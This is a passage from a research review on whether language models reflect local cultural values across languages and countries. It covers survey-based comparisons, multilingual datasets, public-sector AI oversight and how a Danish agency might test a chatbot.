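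The sizes of these gaps are unreliable. On divorce, the study places Nigeria at exactly 1.00 and Japan at exactly 5.00, but a national average could reach the end of the original answer scale only if everyone gave the same extreme answer. The study therefore seems to have stretched the differences between countries, which would enlarge Nigeria's gap and help push Japan's below zero.

### Whether the prompt's language helps newer models

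All nine models in Rystrøm's experiment are long out of date. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) ran the most similar test on newer models in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, putting 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in seven languages. They started with each model's answer in English with no country named, then changed the language and measured whether the answer moved closer to the opinions of people the survey had interviewed in that language. They measured distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

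The answers moved by between 0.105 and 0.137 on average, but little of that movement was toward local opinion. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved 0.012 closer, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B moved farther away, by 0.005, 0.010 and 0.034. This agrees with Vicario and colleagues' conclusion that changing the language changes the answers without reliably making them more local. The experiment is limited by having only one answer per question from each model, because a single answer can never match a divided population, however well the model understands it.

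The same models did better when Wedgwood and colleagues asked them to predict how someone from a named country would answer. Their answers moved closer to the survey by 0.075 for Gemini, 0.073 for GPT-5.4, 0.034 for Qwen and 0.019 for Claude. The gains were largest on religion and small or absent on trust in institutions. These models evidently contain some information about national opinion that they do not use when someone only writes in the language. A more capable model could contain more of this information and still give the same default answers, so capability could increase without improving cultural alignment.

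Models also differ greatly in how much the language of a question affects their answers. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study of Swiss popular votes, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the votes, Claude on 93.8%, Llama on 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. Mistral favoured a yes on 17% of the votes in German and on 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared English and Chinese and found significant differences on a few cultural dimensions for GPT and DeepSeek, but none for most other dimensions and models.

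Other studies found that the local language does help. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), GPT-4.1 matched Chinese values closely when the researchers prompted it in Simplified Chinese. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) used 1,623 Arabic prompts and scored the cultural appropriateness of the replies from 1 to 5. All but one of the models did worse when the prompts were in English or Chinese. Gemini 3.1, which scored highest in Arabic, fell from 3.92 to 3.26 in English and 3.07 in Chinese.

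That seems to conflict with *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which compared 26 models with local values in the Middle East and North Africa. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the match by 0.050 points on average, and nearly every model did worse, including those specialised in Arabic. The results cannot show whether weaker language skills or poorer cultural understanding caused the drop.

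The two Middle Eastern results may both be right, because they measure different things. A model can write a tactful, appropriate reply for an Arabic reader and still misjudge what most Egyptians think about divorce. Rystrøm's experiment concerns opinions, so *The Alignment Veto* is the closer comparison, and it agrees with Wedgwood and colleagues that using the local language doesn't reliably make a model reflect local opinion.

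The studies by Havaldar, Vicario and Wedgwood and their colleagues support the claim that fluency is not enough, but they do not repeat Rystrøm's test of it, because they compare languages or prompts rather than following a family of models as its language skills improve. *The Culture Funnel* suggests why more languages need not bring more culture. Adding languages to the training data raised the overall share of cultural content less and less, and adding translated text did not make the content more culturally diverse. How the data was gathered mattered more. Aya, a dataset that a large multilingual community helped create, covers more than 60 languages, and over 68% of its samples contain cultural content.

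## What the work means for governance and for developers

Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that cultural alignment takes dedicated effort, but they recommend distribution-based methods and community participation only for future research. They do not say what a regulator should require or what a buyer should ask for. They mention audits of cultural alignment only when reviewing earlier work, and they credit the idea to others, including Kirk and Hale.

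### PRISM and Aya

The paper names two datasets that already draw on a wider range of people. One is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, described themselves and then talked to 21 language models. Some conversations were about subjects that divide the participant's own community. Participants rated up to four competing replies on a sliding scale. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so developers can see who liked which reply, whereas most feedback data shows only an average.

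All the participants spoke English, however, and the researchers could match their samples to census data only for the United Kingdom and the United States. Developers therefore can't learn much from PRISM about how Danes want a model to answer them in Danish. The results also raise the possibility that many people don't much want a model that shares their values. Nearly all participants agreed that a model should be factual and fluent, but their scores for the importance of value alignment, on a scale from 0 to 100, varied widely around an average of 54.

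In *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) present 204,114 examples of a request and a good answer, which fluent speakers wrote or edited in 65 languages. Only about 2% of the examples are in English. Developers can use the dataset in post-training to teach a model to follow instructions without relying on translated English data.

Aya's weakness is its narrow pool of contributors. For some languages, one or two people wrote most of the examples, so their opinions can stand in for a whole culture. Singh and colleagues note that the French examples might reflect France much more than Senegal or Québec. More than two thirds of the registered contributors were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men. Aya also gives a model examples of how to answer but doesn't show how opinion divides in a population, so a developer who wanted to match that distribution would still need survey data.

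### Oversight in public agencies

Rystrøm has also studied how public bodies oversee AI. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. The paper is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, rather than cultural values.

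They found that particular events triggered oversight. Project teams would consult the data protection or cybersecurity unit when they started a project, processed a new kind of data or added a feature. Agencies generally did not treat oversight as ongoing after approval. The compliance units were separate from the project teams and could veto their work, and some officials admitted to shrinking projects before showing them to these units. Well-established governance generally existed only where the law required it. Only one official could identify an AI-specific body with formal authority.

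Schmitz and colleagues recommend moving much of the oversight into the departments that use the agents, with some central coordination. They also make three proposals for people who design oversight tools:

- Technical teams and subject experts should be able to use the tools separately, because agencies usually split these jobs.
- Non-technical staff should help design the controls they will have to use.
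- The tools should allow for old and partly manual systems, with a person ready to step in where automated oversight falls short.

Six interviews in one country are thin evidence. All six officials came through a certificate course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so they probably knew more about the subject than most of their colleagues.

Two of the lessons carry over to cultural values, though Schmitz and colleagues do not make the connection. One is that an approval covers only the model the agency tested. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.703 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.745. If an agency approved Opus 4.6 and an update replaced it with Opus 4.7, the agency would be using a model with different stated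 opinions. A review triggered only by new projects or features could miss the change.

People who know the users also have to help judge the system. A technical team can measure error rates, but a caseworker is more likely to notice when a reply is written as if the family were American.

### What developers test and report

Buyers can learn little about a model's multilingual safety from its developer's own documents. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) examined 24 leading models with system reports. Twenty of the models had wide language support, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

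Newer figures look no better. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) checked 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. Only four came with multilingual safety results: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers reported no multilingual test of any kind for 35% of the releases. The two surveys chose their models differently, so comparing them can't establish a trend. Developers may also run tests without publishing them.

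Even a full safety report would not establish whether a model reflects local values. A model can refuse in perfect Danish to help with a crime and still assume American attitudes to abortion. Many of the available tests also measure local culture poorly. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each language in each of 242 test datasets as a separate entry and found that 56% of the entries were translations from English.

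One lesson from safety testing does apply, which is to check a model's worst result in any language as well as its average. Yong and colleagues reanalysed harmlessness scores for four older models in ten languages. ChatGPT averaged 85.6 and Google's PaLM 2 averaged 82.2, but ChatGPT's lowest score was 62.6 and PaLM 2's was 70.1. Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

This literature does not settle whether EU law requires developers to evaluate their models in each language. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) mentions the EU's AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models as examples of safety efforts. It advises policymakers to encourage, rather than require, developers to report which languages a model supports and how well it performs in each, and to support the creation of local test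 sets. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments include a promise by companies on multilingual and contextual evaluation, but an agency probably can't enforce a promise made at a summit. It can write the same demand into its contract with the supplier, and it should do so without waiting for the law.

### A Danish agency chooses a model

The following example applies the research to an invented agency and is not Rystrøm's own. The agency wants a chatbot to answer citizens' questions about parental leave, divorce and care for elderly parents. What the law says doesn't depend on public opinion, but values affect what the chatbot mentions first, what it assumes about a household, and whether it suggests asking relatives for help.

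Existing tests don't cover this. *SDUs DAISY* (2026) tests factual knowledge of Danish cultural heritage, which a model could have without understanding how Danes feel about divorce. EuroEval's *European Values Evaluation Pipeline* scores a model from 0% to 100% on how closely it matches European values, and a model could score well by resembling Europeans in general. The agency would need at least three tests of its own.

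| What the agency tests | What it compares the results with | What should follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined interviews in Danish, in at least two formats | Survey answers from Denmark, overall and by group | Investigate |
| Replies to typical citizens' questions | Ratings by users and caseworkers | Stop if any group finds too many replies unacceptable |
| The same question from users with different names, ages or religions | The replies to one another | Stop if the advice differs without a lawful reason |

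How well the model matches the survey should not be the only basis for stopping or approving the project, because imagined interviews are weak evidence of how a model will advise people.

The right population is the people who use the service, not Danish speakers in general. It includes immigrants who write in Danish. If the agency serves the whole Danish Realm, the population also includes people in Greenland and the Faroe Islands. The European Values Study will cover both places for the first time under a project described in the Carlsberg Foundation's *Establishment of a European Value Study (EVS) data infrastructure* (2025). National surveys interview few people from small groups. With 50 respondents, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points takes about 400 respondents. The agency would probably have to recruit its own panels.

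It should also write some new questions and ask both people and the model. Wightman and colleagues warn that current models have very likely memorised the World Values Survey's questions and results.

Scoring also needs care, because a model can look well aligned by picking the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. In Wightman and colleagues' study, the two models that tended to do this, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, got the two highest scores. The agency should therefore compare the spread of answers on each topic rather than rely on one overall score. If it uses another model as a judge, it can have human annotators check the judge's assessments, as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) did in a safety-testing exercise in ten languages.

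The agency would run all the tests before signing a contract and repeat them whenever the supplier updates the model or the agency changes its instructions. It should also run a shorter set every few months, in case the supplier has changed something without saying so. The contract should require notice of updates and let the agency keep the old version while it tests the new one.

Staff should fix the limits before they see any results. They might require every group of users to find at least 80% of replies acceptable, however high the average is. The 80% is an illustration, and the right figure depends on how much harm a bad reply does. If results fell after an update by more than they usually vary between repeated tests, the agency would return to the old version. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the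 question for any system is whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and that institutions have to keep answering it. The agency's limits are one such answer, so it should publish them and give citizens a way to object.

### Adapting, tuning or building a model

If the chatbot fails, the agency's easiest remedy is to tell it more about its users, such as that they live in Denmark. Wedgwood and colleagues' results suggest that naming the country helps more than writing in the country's language, although the study tested predictions of survey answers, not advice.

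A developer could go further and adapt the model to each person. Kirk and colleagues' results give this some support. In their US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of producing a participant's favourite among the replies on offer, so no single model is likely to satisfy most people. But the system would have to collect or guess personal details, and it would stereotype people when it guessed wrong. It's also hard to see how a public body could defend giving two citizens different advice based on their inferred religions.

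Local tuning, which means further training on local material, has shown promise in Danish. In *DaKultur* (2025), 63 native speakers tested three versions of Llama 2, an older open model, in 1,038 interactions. All three versions had learned to follow instructions from translated data, and one had also trained on Danish text. *DaKultur* reports that training on native-speaker data can more than double the share of acceptable responses. However, the participants judged cultural awareness, not whether responses matched Danish opinion. The agency would also have to repeat the tuning to benefit from a better base model.

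Building a national model is the most expensive option. Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture* describes BharatGen, an Indian government initiative whose researchers trained a model from scratch. Indian languages made up 25% of its training data, compared with about 0.01% for large mainstream models. Local ownership lets a country decide what goes into a model and when it changes. But many communities lack the money to build one, and people may disagree about who should govern the model and what it should leave out.

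A model's origin is also a poor guide to its values. DataEthics.eu's *Are you all for European Values, Chose a European AI Service* recommends European models after asking several models what values American, Chinese and European models reflect. It used a comparison site that the Danish digital agency supports. The answers show how the models describe each other, not how they behave. In Wightman and colleagues' comparison with European respondents, the French company Mistral had one of the highest scores (0.71) and one of the lowest (0.58), while the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 0.61.

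It makes sense for the Danish agency to start with a strong general model, tell it where its users live, and then test it. Local tuning is worth paying for if the tests show a problem that instructions can't fix. The agency may be justified in choosing a national model to control data and updates, but not to get Danish values.

### Minorities within a country

Wightman and colleagues found that models agreed more with richer and better-educated Europeans. Agreement with Muslims was 0.035 below the average, the largest shortfall of any social group in the study. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09. The researchers prompted the models only in English. They suggest that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may explain part of the pattern, because most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer. Closing the gap completely could therefore mean weakening models'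 support for equal rights, which few developers would want.

Matching the national average does little for a small group. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the population, and 80% of the minority favours something that 30% of everyone else favours. The national figure is 32.5%. A model that ignored the minority would estimate 30%, which is only 2.5 points off and would easily pass a national test, but its estimate would be wrong by 50 points for the minority.

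Choosing a model by its average rating carries the same risk. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups of Americans pick one model for everybody. When 100 white participants chose, the average rating across the whole population tended to be higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. A representative panel doesn't guarantee a minority much influence either, since a group making up 5% of the population would have about five of the 100 seats. To protect such groups through the participation that Rystrøm and his co-authors ask for, developers will have to recruit them in numbers above their share of the population and report their results separately.
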